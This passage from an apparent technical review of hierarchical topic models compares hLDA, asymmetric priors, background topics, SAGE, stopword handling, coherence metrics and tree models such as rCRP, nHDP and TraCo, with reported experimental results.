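A three-level path can also be ambiguous if its middle topic is a blend of the root and the leaf. The path's documents normally fill a triangle with a topic at each corner, but in this case the triangle collapses into a line and the middle topic is no longer a corner. The earlier LDA work that Chakraborty and colleagues build on identifies only the corners, so it would miss the middle topic.

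Even if we know the topics and shares exactly, we can't always tell which level a word came from. In a half-root document from tree A, each use of "model" has a one-in-three chance of coming from the root, and the text doesn't show which uses did. A level allocation is a guess about a single draw, so it stays uncertain whenever both topics use the word, even when the topics and shares are identifiable.

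### How often the sampler finds the right tree

In their first simulations, Blei and colleagues recovered the exact tree 30 to 70 percent of the time, depending on its shape. They generated 50 corpora from each shape, and every corpus had 100 documents of 1,000 words and a vocabulary of 100 terms. The table gives the number of corpora, out of 50, with each result:

| Leaves in the tree | Leaves under each second-level topic | Exact tree | One leaf wrong | Two leaves wrong | Other errors |
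|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7, 6, 5 | 35 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 22 | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 24 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 22 | 6, 6, 6, 4 | 26 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 | 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 25 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 27 | 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 15 | 20 | 8 | 7 |

The smallest tree was the easiest to recover and the largest was the hardest. The largest tree had 27 leaves and 100 documents, or fewer than four documents per leaf on average. Many leaves therefore had little evidence to support them, even though the documents were long.

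In their later paper, *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (2007), Blei and colleagues ran another test on ten simulated data sets, each with 100 documents of 250 words. They recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. The paper's drawings show the errors in the other two. In one, a single document moved from a leaf with 17 documents to a neighbouring leaf with 22. In the other, two neighbouring leaves with 52 and 15 documents merged into one.

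Blei and colleagues report that the fitted tree, with its merged leaves, had a higher posterior probability than the true tree because the data set was finite. The merging therefore wasn't a failure of the search, and a longer run or a better algorithm would not have favored the true tree.

Both tests used topics that were easy to tell apart. The later one set $\eta$ to 0.005 with a vocabulary of 100, so two words drawn from the same topic would be identical about two times in three. Most topics therefore consisted largely of one or two words, and a parent and child would seldom share many words. Under the prior for the leaf topics in the journal-abstract tree, the chance of drawing the same word twice is about one in 500. Blei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated topics were probably very different from each other, and that trees are harder to identify when topics are similar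 or words have several meanings. The tests therefore provide little evidence about cases like "into" and "out".

The sampler can also get stuck at a local optimum, a poor arrangement that no small change improves. Blei and colleagues used 25 restarts in their first paper, and in the later one they describe restarting "a handful of times" as usual practice. Restarting can fix a poor search, but it can't help when the wrong tree is more probable, as with the merged leaves, or when two trees fit equally well, as with trees A and B.

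Koltcov and colleagues found large differences between runs on real text. They ran hLDA ten times at each of several values of $\eta$ on collections that people had already sorted into categories. One contained 11,967 abstracts from Web of Science, a database of research papers, in 7 fields and 33 narrower areas. With $\eta = 0.001$, the number of second-level topics ranged from 482 to 652. With $\eta = 0.2$, it ranged from 2 to 5, and with $\eta = 0.5$ it was 2 every time. The runs agreed best at settings where they produced far fewer topics than there were human categories.

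Koltcov and colleagues conclude that hLDA is too unstable for practical use. That goes somewhat further than their results, since they report the spread across runs but not how good the most probable run was. They also compare the number of topics, not the levels of words. But the number of topics is connected to the levels of words, because the branches determine which documents share a parent. If a run puts two groups of abstracts under the same second-level topic, a word they share can go to that topic. If another run puts the groups on separate branches, the word has to go to the root or appear once in each branch.

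## Can a stopword list or a background topic do the root's job?

A flat topic model can also separate common words from the rest. Its prior can allow some topics to be common in every document, it can include a background topic that all documents share, or its users can delete common words before fitting it. A tree adds levels between the general and specific topics, for words that only some groups of documents share.

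Blei and colleagues fitted a flat LDA model with 50 topics for comparison with their tree, and it shows what can happen without any of these measures. They print the five most probable words for each of ten randomly chosen topics. "The" is in all ten lists. Of the 50 words printed, 39 are function words, and five of the lists contain only function words. Two of those five lists are identical, containing "the", "of", "a", "is" and "in".

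hLDA's root is the obvious place for function words, but in LDA every topic is open to every document, so any of the 50 could supply "the". Whether one topic ends up with most of the function words depends largely on the document-level prior.

### Letting some topics be common everywhere

The usual document-level prior in LDA is symmetric, which means that it gives every topic the same expected share of a document. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Rethinking LDA*, tried an asymmetric prior, under which the expected shares can differ. In the Gibbs sampler, the weight of topic $t$ for a word $w$ in document $d$ becomes

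$$\text{weight}(t) = (n_{d,t} + \alpha\, m_t) \times \hat\beta_t(w).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a total for all topics together, and $m_t$ is topic $t$'s portion of it. With $T$ topics, a symmetric prior sets every $m_t$ to $1/T$. Wallach and colleagues instead learn the portions from the corpus, by giving them a prior of their own with parameter $\alpha'$. On average, the portion is then

$$m_t = \frac{\hat N_t + \alpha'/T}{\sum_s \hat N_s + \alpha'},$$

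where $\hat N_t$ is a count that lies between the number of documents using topic $t$ and the number of words assigned to it. A topic that many documents use therefore becomes more probable in all the others. Nobody has to specify which topic this will be or which words it will contain. If $\alpha'$ is very large, the counts stop mattering and the prior is symmetric again.

They tested this on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, with function words (stopwords) left in, and on small sets of newsgroup posts and *New York Times* articles with stopwords already removed. For each corpus they compared the four combinations of symmetric or asymmetric document-level and topic-word priors. They ran each combination five times at 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics.

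The table shows some of the patent topics from the 50-topic models, both with a symmetric topic-word prior. The weight is $\alpha m_t$.

| Rank by use | Symmetric document-level prior | Weight | Asymmetric document-level prior | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, field, emission, an, electron | 0.080 | the, a, of, to, and | 0.895 |
| 5 | a, the, carbon, and, gas | 0.080 | carbon, nanotubes, nanotube, catalyst | 0.187 |
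| 10 | the, of, a, to, and | 0.080 | sub, is, c, or, and | 0.043 |
| 20 | of, a, surface, the, with | 0.080 | fullerene, compound, fullerenes | 0.061 |
| 30 | the, a, and, to, is | 0.080 | material, particles, coating, inorganic | 0.044 |

Function words are prominent in all five topics with the symmetric prior, but mostly in the top topic with the asymmetric one. The tenth topic still mixes a few with what look like leftover formatting codes for subscripts and superscripts. Wallach and colleagues conclude that the asymmetric prior confines stopwords to "a small number of more frequently used topics", which is slightly different from hLDA's single root.

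A weight of 0.895 counts for less than one extra word, but it can still affect which topics the model uses for an abstract of about 100 words. Suppose that half of a 100-word abstract consists of function words and half of words about its subject. The model could use a function-word topic and a separate subject topic, or one topic that mixes the two kinds equally. Both options fit the abstract equally well, so the choice depends on the prior. If every topic has a weight of 0.080, the prior favours the single mixed topic by about 18 to 1, because such low weights favour documents that come mostly from one topic. If we raise only the function-word topic's weight to 0.895, the odds become about 15 to 1 in favour of separate topics. These odds are for one document and multiply across the corpus. They leave out the topic-word prior, which can also favour separate topics, as in the example with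 "neuron" and "market".

The asymmetric prior changed prediction much less than it changed the topics. It raised the average probability of a word in patent abstracts outside the training set by only 3 to 5 percent. It also improved the fit to the training text and topic assignments, by 0.29 in log probability per word for the patents and by 0.03 for each of the other two corpora. The corpora differ in other ways too, but a larger gain on the patents is what we would expect if the prior helps mainly by handling function words.

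The common topics also split up less with the asymmetric prior when the number of topics grew. Wallach and colleagues took the largest topic in a 25-topic model of the patents and checked where its words went in a 100-topic model. Seven topics held 80 percent of them with the asymmetric prior, while the symmetric prior spread them over many more.

Learning the portions in full is slow, so they also tried estimating a single best value for each portion. With 25 topics, this cut the running time on the patents from over four hours to under 30 minutes, and the results were about as good.

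### Why an asymmetric topic-word prior didn't help

An asymmetric topic-word prior might seem the more direct solution, since it can take into account that "the" is a common word. Under this prior, the smoothed frequency of a word in a topic is

$$\hat\beta_t(w) = \frac{n_{t,w} + c\, b(w)}{n_t + c},$$

where $b(w)$ is the word's expected frequency and $c$ controls the strength of the prior. The difficulty is that $b$ is the same for every topic. Suppose "the" makes up 6 percent of the patent text and $b$ matches this. An empty topic then gives "the" a probability of 6 percent, compared with about 0.016 percent under a symmetric prior over the 6,068 words in the vocabulary. Every topic has become a better place for "the", when the aim was to have it in only a few.

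Wallach and colleagues make the same point more generally. They argue that topics should be distinct and that a shared prior on words makes them all resemble the whole corpus. A document-level prior can account for common words without making topics more alike, because it makes a topic more frequent without changing the other topics' words.

Their results support this argument. An asymmetric topic-word prior combined with a symmetric document-level prior did so badly on the news and newsgroup texts that they left it out of the graph. When both priors could be asymmetric, the topic-word prior fitted to the patents was effectively symmetric, because the parameter that pulls $b$ towards equal frequencies had a median of around $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion. Allowing both priors to be asymmetric worked as well as the recommended combination on the patents and newsgroup posts but did poorly on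 the news articles, probably because the sampler had many more possibilities to explore.

### Building the background into the model

Instead of letting a common topic emerge, a model can reserve a place for it. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers (2006), in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, give each word occurrence three possible sources: the ordinary topics, a background topic that all documents share, and a list of "special words" that belongs to one document. The probability of a word is

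$$p(w \mid d) = \lambda_{d,0} \sum_t \theta_{d,t}\, \beta_t(w) + \lambda_{d,1}\, \psi_d(w) + \lambda_{d,2}\, \Omega(w),$$

where $\psi_d$ is the document's own word distribution, $\Omega$ is the background topic, and the three values of $\lambda$ are the document's shares for the three sources. The sampler chooses a source for each occurrence in the same way that hLDA chooses a level.

The symmetric prior on the three sources in effect favors the background over any single topic. Before the model sees any data, the background has an expected share of one third, while each of the 200 topics in Chemudugunta and colleagues' main experiments has an expected share of one six-hundredth. Wallach and colleagues learn a similar asymmetry from the corpus, whereas Chemudugunta and colleagues chose in advance which topic would be common.

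The model learned a different background for each of four corpora. For NIPS papers its top words were "set", "number", "results", "case" and "problem". For patents they included "fig", "claim" and the stem "invent", and for news stories "nation", "presid" and "polici". None of these is a function word. Chemudugunta and colleagues removed stopwords from another corpus in the same paper, a set of articles mentioning Enron, and presumably did so here too. If so, the background filled with other common words, as the root of the ClueWeb12 tree did.

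The background made up 10 percent of the words in the NIPS papers, 5 percent in the patents, 6 percent in the news stories and 11 percent in documents from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The special words made up a larger share of every corpus, up to 58 percent in the patents. Once the model was given 10 to 20 percent of a test document, it predicted the rest better than LDA did. But a version without the background also beat LDA, so most of the improvement may have come from the special words.

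Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, avoid choosing a source for each word. Their model, known as SAGE, stores a topic as a set of differences from a shared baseline:

$$\beta_t(w) = \frac{\exp\left(m(w) + \delta_t(w)\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(m(v) + \delta_t(v)\right)}.$$

Here $m(w)$ is the logarithm of the word's baseline frequency, and $\delta_t(w)$ is the topic's deviation from it. Suppose the baseline is 6 percent for "the" and 0.01 percent for "neuron". A neuroscience topic could have a deviation of 5 for "neuron" and zero for every other word. "Neuron" then rises to about 1.5 percent of the topic, while "the" falls only slightly, to about 5.9 percent.

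"The" is in every SAGE topic, at close to its usual frequency. This does no harm if people read each topic by its deviations, which don't include "the". The model also doesn't have to infer whether a particular "the" came from the background or the topic. *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text* describes two advantages of this design. A preference for zero deviations helps prevent overfitting, and several influences on a document's words can be combined by adding their deviations.

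The baseline is the same for every topic, which isn't always realistic. If papers in one field use "we" twice as often as papers in another, the model has to represent the difference as a deviation from the baseline, even though it has little to do with subject matter. A follow-up paper, *Sparse Additive Text Models with Low Rank Background*, argues that a single baseline may be too strong an assumption and lets the baseline vary to a limited extent.

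### Deleting the common words

Most users of LDA simply delete function words before fitting the model. Blei and colleagues call this a reasonable ad hoc solution for English text, but note that it doesn't extend to other kinds of data, such as images of scenes, for which there is no standard list of visual equivalents of function words.

Deleting stopwords can also move the problem to the next most common words. Wallach illustrates this in *Statistical Topic Models for Studying Collaborative Processes* with an imagined conversation between a modeller and a patent researcher. The researcher complains that all the topics consist of "the", "and" and "of", so the modeller recommends removing stopwords. The topics then all consist of "invention", "present" and "thereof", so the modeller recommends a second stopword list for patents. Wallach tells the same story with "data", "model" and "results"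 in a separate set of slides, *topic models*.

A second list is harder to justify than the first because it would delete words that are common but also meaningful, such as "model" and "data" in machine-learning papers. Wallach and colleagues recommend keeping a short, standard list of determiners, prepositions and conjunctions, mainly to save computing time, and leaving the other common words to the asymmetric prior.

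In *Assessing topic model relevance*, Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2019) fitted LDA to posts from online forums for families affected by autism and asked ten people to mark the low-information words in the resulting topics. The evaluators marked 71 percent of the words when no stopwords were deleted, and still marked 26 percent after a standard list of 127 stopwords was deleted. Words such as "child", "son" and "autism" are so common in this corpus that they give little information about a particular post.

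Another option is to delete stopwords after fitting, as Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno do in *Pulling Out the Stops* (2017), though Fan and colleagues note that someone still has to compile the list. Deleting the words changes the topics that people read but not the assignments behind them. If a topic is half "the" and half "neuron", removing "the" leaves a pure "neuron" topic. Deletion works less well if function words have shaped which documents share a topic, for example because some authors write "we" more often than others.

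### Coherence scores can favour stopwords

Researchers often compare topic models by coherence, a score meant to reflect whether a topic's top words belong together. Fan and colleagues show that a common version of this score can favour topics full of stopwords. For a topic's $M$ most probable words, $v_1, \dots, v_M$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{M} \log \frac{D(v_i, v_j) + 1}{D(v_i)},$$

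where $D(v_i)$ is the number of documents containing $v_i$ and $D(v_i, v_j)$ is the number containing both words. The score is high when the second word is usually present wherever the first one is. This is true of related words that appear only together, but also of any two words that are in nearly every document. In the autism posts, "and" and "the" occur together in 58 percent of documents, while "autism" and "child" do so in only 3 percent.

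Fan and colleagues compared standard LDA with a model that has a designated stopword topic, using the autism posts, reports of workplace accidents and NIPS abstracts. Coherence scores are negative here, so values closer to zero are better.

| Corpus | Standard LDA: coherence | Standard LDA: stopwords in top 30 | With a stopword topic: coherence | With a stopword topic: stopwords in top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
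| Autism posts | −45.5 | 76% | −143.3 | 10% |
| Accident reports | −68.2 | 39% | −171.9 | 5% |
| NIPS abstracts | −71.2 | 8% | −86.7 | 4% |

Standard LDA scores better on coherence in all three corpora, even though its topics contain more stopwords. Across all the methods tested, the correlation between coherence and the share of words that weren't stopwords was −0.46 (p = 0.08). This is only moderate evidence of a general trend, but it doesn't support using coherence to detect stopwords in topics.

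They make a similar criticism of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Their argument is weaker here, because two words that appear in every document have a PMI of zero, while two rare words that always occur together have a high one. Stopwords have an advantage only over pairs with negative scores, although the average scores in these experiments were negative.

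As an alternative, Fan and colleagues propose averaging the logarithm of each top word's "lift", which is its frequency in the topic divided by its frequency in the corpus. Log lift is nearly the same quantity as a deviation in SAGE, and it is close to zero when a word is about as frequent in the topic as in the corpus. The average had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of non-stopwords.

Fan and colleagues' stopword topic also helps to explain why the asymmetric topic-word prior failed in Wallach and colleagues' experiments. Wallach and colleagues used the same prior for every topic, while Fan and colleagues use different ones. One of their 20 topics has a flat prior, and the other 19 have a prior that gives low weight to words that occur in most documents. This makes common words more likely to be assigned to the topic with the flat prior. Outside that topic, stopwords made up 5 percent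 of the top words for the autism posts, 1 percent for the accident reports and none for the NIPS abstracts.

Standard LDA with tuned priors did much worse, with stopwords making up 29 to 38 percent of the top words. This may not be fair evidence against Wallach and colleagues' approach, because Fan and colleagues describe the tuning as a search over values of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ and don't make clear whether $\alpha$ could differ between topics.

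### What a tree adds

A background topic works like a root with all the other topics directly below it, so it can hold words that every document shares, but not words that only a group of related documents share. In the tree of computer science abstracts, papers on different kinds of algorithms can share a middle topic that contains "algorithm", while papers on databases have a different one. A flat model could also have a topic containing "algorithm", and an asymmetric prior could make it fairly common. But the prior would record only how common the topic is, not which more specialised topics belong with it. Blei and colleagues make this point when they say LDA's topics have no notion of abstraction.

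In their experiments, hLDA also predicted held-out journal abstracts better than LDA did. This was true for every number of LDA topics they tried, in a range around the 140 or so topics that hLDA had found. They attribute hLDA's advantage to the restriction that each document must use a single path, and expect LDA to do better when it can have many more topics. If they used the usual symmetric document-level prior for LDA, part of the gap could come from how LDA handles function words under that prior. Comparing hLDA with a version of LDA that has an asymmetric prior or an added background topic would show how much the middle levels of the tree contribute.

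### A fixed background share in a topic model built from an SAE

Girrbach and Akata use a background term in a topic model that they build from a sparse autoencoder. They first train the SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole document or image. They then treat each latent as a topic and its share of the total activation as the topic's share of the document. An SAE latent has no word distribution, so they freeze the SAE and learn one for each latent by fitting

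$$p(w \mid d) = 0.3\, P_0(w) + 0.7 \sum_k \theta_{d,k}\, \beta_k(w),$$

where $P_0(w)$ is the word's overall frequency. The purpose of the background term is to account for generally frequent words so that the latents' topics don't have to.

Unlike the background in Chemudugunta and colleagues' model, this one has fixed contents and a fixed share, so a change in the background can't be mistaken for a change in the topics, as in the example of trees A and B. But the fixed background doesn't reduce the share of the latents' output taken up by a word that is equally common in every document. If a word makes up 1 percent of every document, the background supplies 0.3 percentage points and the latents must supply the other 0.7. Since the latents account for 70 percent of the document, the word still has to make up 1 percent of their output, the same as with no background. The background makes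 more difference for words with uneven use. If the same word made up 2 percent of some documents and 0.3 percent of others, the background alone would supply enough of it for the second group, and their topics could leave the word out.

Two other steps probably do more to keep common words out of the topics. Girrbach and Akata delete stopwords before they learn the word distributions. They also give each word a weight in the fitting objective, which is lower for words that appear in more documents and zero for words that appear in all of them, so including a word that appears in every document doesn't improve the objective.

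They tested background shares from 0.1 to 0.9 on five text collections. A language model rated how well each topic's top words belonged together, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 50 topics, the average rating was 77.8 at a share of 0.1, 78.2 at 0.2, 77.3 at 0.3 and 69.9 at 0.9. The topics became steadily more different from one another as the share rose. The exact share therefore matters little at the low end, but they didn't test a share of zero, so the results don't show whether the background is needed once the stopwords are gone.

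Common words still caused some trouble in the image experiments, where the words came from automatically written captions. Girrbach and Akata report that some latents represent visual concepts that are hard to put into words, and that the topics for these latents end up with high-frequency words. When they compared the contents of large image collections, they also discarded any topic active in more than 30 percent of the images, which resembles stopword removal for whole topics. The SAE is already frozen when they fit the background term, so the term affects only the word lists, not which latents fire or what their decoder directions contain. They leave a hierarchical version of the model to future work.

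## Should a child topic repeat its parent's words?

"Parent" can have two meanings in a topic tree. In hLDA, a parent topic holds the words its documents share, and its children hold the rest. In other models, a parent summarises its children, so a word that is frequent in all the children is also frequent in the parent. A broad word such as "model" could therefore belong to the parent alone in hLDA, but to the parent and every child in these other models.

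### Shared vocabulary or a summary

Blei and colleagues drew this distinction in their first hLDA paper, where they contrasted hLDA with earlier models that assume parents and children have similar word distributions. They gave an extreme case that hLDA allows, in which the root contains only function words and no topic below it contains any. A leaf topic in such a tree contains only words that distinguish its documents from others.

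The idea of a parent as a summary is familiar from hierarchical clustering, which puts similar items into groups and similar groups into larger groups. A parent cluster contains all the members of its children, so its average is an average of theirs. Pachinko allocation has the same property. It takes its name from a Japanese game in which balls bounce down through rows of pins. Li and McCallum (2008), in *Pachinko Allocation*, concentrate on a version with a root, a row of "super-topics", a row of "sub-topics" and the words themselves. Only the sub-topics produce words. A super-topic is a distribution over sub-topics, so the words that come through super-topic $i$ in a document have probabilities

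$$p(w \mid i) = \sum_j \theta_{ij}\, \beta_j(w),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the share that super-topic $i$ gives to sub-topic $j$. If it draws equally on two sub-topics in which "model" makes up 4 and 2 percent, "model" makes up 3 percent of its words. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values, so a parent of this kind can't contain a word that all its children lack. In hLDA, "model" could make up 20 percent of the parent and be absent from every child.

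### A prior that copies the parent

Between these two extremes are models in which the parent has its own words but its children tend to resemble it. The difference from hLDA is in the topic-word prior. hLDA draws every topic independently, while an inheritance prior centres each child on its parent:

$$\text{hLDA:}\quad \beta_{\text{child}} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta, \dots, \eta) \qquad\qquad \text{Inheritance:}\quad \beta_{\text{child}} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(c\,\beta_{\text{parent}})$$

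The number $c$ controls how closely the child follows the parent. In a child topic with $n$ words, of which $n_w$ are the word $w$, the smoothed frequencies are

$$\frac{n_w + \eta}{n + V\eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n_w + c\,\beta_{\text{parent}}(w)}{n + c}.$$

Wallach and colleagues used the second formula for their asymmetric topic-word prior, but here the expected frequencies come from the parent, so they differ from branch to branch.

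Suppose "model" makes up 5 percent of the parent, the vocabulary has 1,000 words and $\eta$ is 0.1. Setting $c$ to 100 gives both priors the same total weight. The probability of "model" in the child is then:

| Words already in the child | Independent prior | Inheritance prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| 900, none of them "model" | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 950, of which 50 are "model" | 4.8% | 5.2% |

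The inheritance prior starts a new child topic as a copy of its parent, while hLDA's prior starts it with all words equally likely. In the second row, if a document uses the parent and child equally, the next occurrence of "model" in that document has about a one in 500 chance of being assigned to the child under hLDA and a one in 11 chance under inheritance. By the third row, the child has enough occurrences of "model" assigned to it that the prior hardly matters.

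In *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, Eshima and Mochihashi (2023) use a more flexible prior of this type, the hierarchical Pitman-Yor process. This process takes a little probability from each word already in the child topic and redistributes it according to the parent's word frequencies, so the parent's influence fades more slowly as the child grows. They chose it to make parents and children similar in meaning while letting topics become more specific with depth.

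Inheritance also makes common words less likely to leave the children. In the earlier example of the "neuron" and "market" documents, which used independent topics, a root containing every "the" was 382 times as probable as an empty root. If each child instead inherits from the root, with $c = 0.3$ to match the total weight of the original prior, the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. When the root contains only "the", each child's prior favors "the" as well, so the first "neuron" in a child has a probability of 0.5 percent instead of one third. If $c$ is ten times as large, the empty root becomes the more probable one by several thousand to 1, and each child has its own copy of "the".

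### The recursive Chinese restaurant process

A model can also connect parent and child topics through the route that words take down the tree. *Modeling Topic Hierarchies with the Recursive Chinese Restaurant Process* (Kim, Kim et al., 2012) introduced a prior, the rCRP, that lets a document use any topic in the tree instead of only those on a single path. When the model was fitted to *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and film ratings, topics became more specialised towards the leaves, and topics in the same immediate family resembled each other more than they resembled topics further away.

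Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *A Hierarchical Aspect-Sentiment Model for Online Reviews*, use the same process for product reviews and spell out its steps. They assign whole sentences to topics, but the rule is easier to follow for a single word. Starting at the root, the sampler chooses among three options:

1. Stay at the current topic, with a weight equal to the number of items assigned to that topic times the word's probability there.
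2. Move to an existing child, with a weight equal to the number of items in the child and everything below it times the word's probability in the child.
3. Create a new child, with a weight equal to $\gamma$ times the word's probability in an empty topic.

If the sampler picks the second option, it repeats the choice from the child.

Suppose 600 items are at the parent, 300 are in the branch under child A and 100 are in the branch under child B. "Model" makes up 2 percent of the parent, 4 percent of A and 0.5 percent of B. Multiplying each count by the word's share gives weights of 12, 12 and 0.5, plus a tiny weight for a new child. "Model" therefore stays at the parent about half the time and moves to A about half the time, so both topics can keep a substantial share of its uses.

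Kim, Zhang and colleagues argue that this process keeps parents and children related, because a word can reach a child only after the sampler has assigned it to the parent. By contrast, they found that hLDA's prior tends to put most of a short document into one topic. This often fragments the tree, leaving children unrelated in meaning to their parents.

But a word can pass through a parent topic that doesn't contain it. The weight for moving to A depends on how common "model" is in A, not in the parent. If "model" were absent from the parent in the example, 96 percent of its uses would go to A. In the review model, topics don't inherit from their parents, because every node draws from the same Dirichlet priors. So the rCRP's route allows a child to repeat its parent's words but doesn't encourage it, as a prior centred on the parent would.

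The trees for product reviews do repeat many words. In the laptop tree, the top words of a topic about screens are "screen", "laptop", "look", "display" and "pro". "Screen" is also the first word of the more specific topics about screen size and screen quality. The repetition makes each topic easy to understand without looking at the rest of the tree.

### When a document can use several branches

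hLDA's single path causes another kind of repetition, between branches. Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, give the example of a sports article about an injured player. It needs both sports words and medical words, but neither subject is part of the other. With one path per document, the tree needs a medical topic under sports as well as a separate medical branch, or a topic that mixes the two.

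Their model, the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process or nHDP, lets each word take its own path:

1. All documents share one tree, with an independent Dirichlet prior on every topic.
2. Each document has its own probabilities for moving from a topic to each of its children. These usually favour one main route, with some chance of leaving it.
3. Each document also has a stopping probability for every topic.
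4. Each word starts at the top. At every topic it reaches, it either stops and comes from that topic or moves on to a child.

The injury article can now take "season" from a sports topic and "ligament" from a medical one, so neither branch needs a copy of the other's vocabulary. "Model" could come from an upper topic in either of two branches. The topics below don't need to repeat it, because a document can take some words from upper topics and others from lower ones.

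Paisley and colleagues fitted the nHDP to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages, with vocabularies of about 8,000 words. They used three levels, starting with 20 top-level topics, each with 10 children that had 5 children of their own, for 1,220 topics in all. The stopping probability averaged one third under the prior, so the expected shares of words were one third at the top level, two ninths at the second and four ninths at the third. This is much less top-heavy than the trees Blei and colleagues printed, where the root's expected share was one half.

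The upper topics in the newspaper tree cover broad subjects. A sports topic has individual sports below it, and these seem to divide by team. A foreign affairs topic divides by region and then by smaller region or issue. A typical article used about 12 topics, whereas a three-level hLDA tree would have limited it to three.

These two large trees have no root topic that all documents share. Paisley and colleagues included one only in tests on three smaller collections that still contained stopwords, and they deleted stopwords from the large ones. Without a shared root, a word common to every subject has to appear in many of the top-level topics. This may partly explain why they found many more function words in the Wikipedia topics than in the newspaper ones, despite the deletion. Allowing several branches makes it unnecessary to copy a specialised subject, but a word that every branch uses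 still needs a shared topic.

The nHDP predicted held-out text better than hLDA on all three of the smaller collections when both models used the same type of fitting algorithm. When hLDA used Gibbs sampling instead, the nHDP did better only on the two larger of the three. These tests support giving documents access to more of the tree, but they don't isolate the effect of repeating fewer words.

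The fitting procedure also discourages child topics from repeating their parent's words at the start. Paisley and colleagues first cluster a sample of documents by word frequency and initialise an upper topic from each cluster's average. They then subtract this average from every document in the cluster, replace negative values with zero and rescale what remains before forming the child clusters. If "model" averages 4 percent in a cluster and "neuron" averages 1 percent, a document with 5 percent "model" and 6 percent "neuron" has 1 percent and 5 percent left before rescaling. The child topics therefore begin with little of the parent's vocabulary. Later fitting can change this, but such algorithms often settle near where they begin, so the starting point may have a lasting effect.

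Pachinko allocation instead avoids copying branches by letting a sub-topic have several parents. Li and McCallum imagine a collection in which health often occurs with cooking, and also with insurance and drugs. One super-topic can cover cooking and health while another covers health, insurance and drugs, and both use the same health sub-topic. But super-topics produce no words in this version, so the word "model" has to be in the sub-topics, either in many of them or in one that many super-topics use.

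Hierarchical Pachinko allocation, which Mimno, Li and McCallum introduced in 2007, changes this by giving the upper topics their own word distributions. An upper topic can then produce "model" directly, and the topics below it can leave the word out. Because words can now come from more than one level, the model again has to infer which level produced each one.

### How much do fitted trees repeat?

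Eshima and Mochihashi measured repetition on 2,225 BBC News articles, using 80 percent of them for training. Their overlap score is the average share of top words that a parent and its children have in common, averaged over lists of 5, 10 and 15 words. They also scored the uniqueness of top words across the whole tree, where higher values mean less repetition. They compared their own model, ihLDA, with hLDA, the rCRP and two neural topic models, which use neural networks to infer the topics. All the trees in this table have at most three levels:

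| Model | Parent-child overlap | Uniqueness across the tree | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | 0.03 | 0.36 | 517 |
| rCRP | 0.53 | 0.01 | 278 |
| ihLDA | 0.28 | 0.60 | 38 |
| TSNTM (neural) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 22 |
| nTSNTM (neural) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 68 |

The first three are in the order their designs would suggest. hLDA's independent topics overlap least, and the model with an inheritance prior overlaps much more. But the rCRP's uniqueness score of 0.01 means almost none of its top words were distinctive anywhere in the tree, so its high overlap looks more like a failure to separate topics than useful inheritance from parent topics. Eshima and Mochihashi ran the other models with default settings, so tuning might have improved the rCRP's results.

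hLDA's low overlap isn't entirely a success either, since it divided fewer than 1,800 training articles into 517 topics. Many of these topics were tiny, and a tiny topic can easily have top words that its parent lacks. An independent prior doesn't prevent repetition in larger topics: "said", "year" and "would" are among the top five words of both the root and one of its children in the hLDA tree. In the ihLDA tree, "said" is prominent at the root, in topics about technology and government, and again in topics below those. *Said* is to news articles what "model" is to machine-learning papers.

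*HyHTM* (2023), which presents a topic model based on hyperbolic geometry, also separates how specific a topic is from how related it is to its parent. It measures specialisation as Kim, Kim and colleagues do, by the cosine distance between a topic's word distribution and that of the whole corpus. hLDA's topics became more specialised with depth, but parents and children seemed poorly related. TSNTM's topics were usually generic at every level. A low overlap score can mean either that a child is a good specific topic or that it has nothing to do with its parent.

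In *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat excessive similarity between parent and child topics as a defect. In one example, a parent topic and its children are all about image segmentation, at the same level of detail. They attribute the problem to the decoder, the part of a neural topic model that reconstructs a document's words from its topics. Some decoders use only the lowest topics and build the higher ones as weighted combinations of those, which makes each parent a summary of its children. Others combine all levels, but Wu and colleagues argue that this also gives the levels similar content.

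Their model, TraCo, reconstructs each document separately from every level. For level $\ell$, the word probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}\left(\beta^{(\ell)}\theta^{(\ell)} + \lambda_b\, b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where the softmax turns scores into probabilities, $b^{(\ell)}$ is a bias that includes the top words of the levels immediately above and below, and $\lambda_b$ sets its strength. If "model" is a top word in the level above, the bias already raises its probability, so the child topics gain less by including it. The bias works much like the shared baseline in SAGE. It applies in both directions, though, so it discourages two levels from repeating a word without specifying which of them should keep it.

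Wu and colleagues compared TraCo with seven earlier neural models on five collections. They scored the diversity of each parent and child pair's top words, with higher values meaning less repetition and 1 meaning none. The table also includes TraCo with its special decoder removed:

| Collection | Earlier models, lowest to highest | TraCo without its decoder | TraCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers | 0.603–0.905 | 0.772 | 0.958 |
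| Computational linguistics papers | 0.584–0.902 | 0.795 | 0.932 |
| *New York Times* | 0.501–0.816 | 0.731 | 0.946 |
| Wikipedia | 0.471–0.933 | 0.802 | 0.947 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.563–0.832 | 0.719 | 0.895 |

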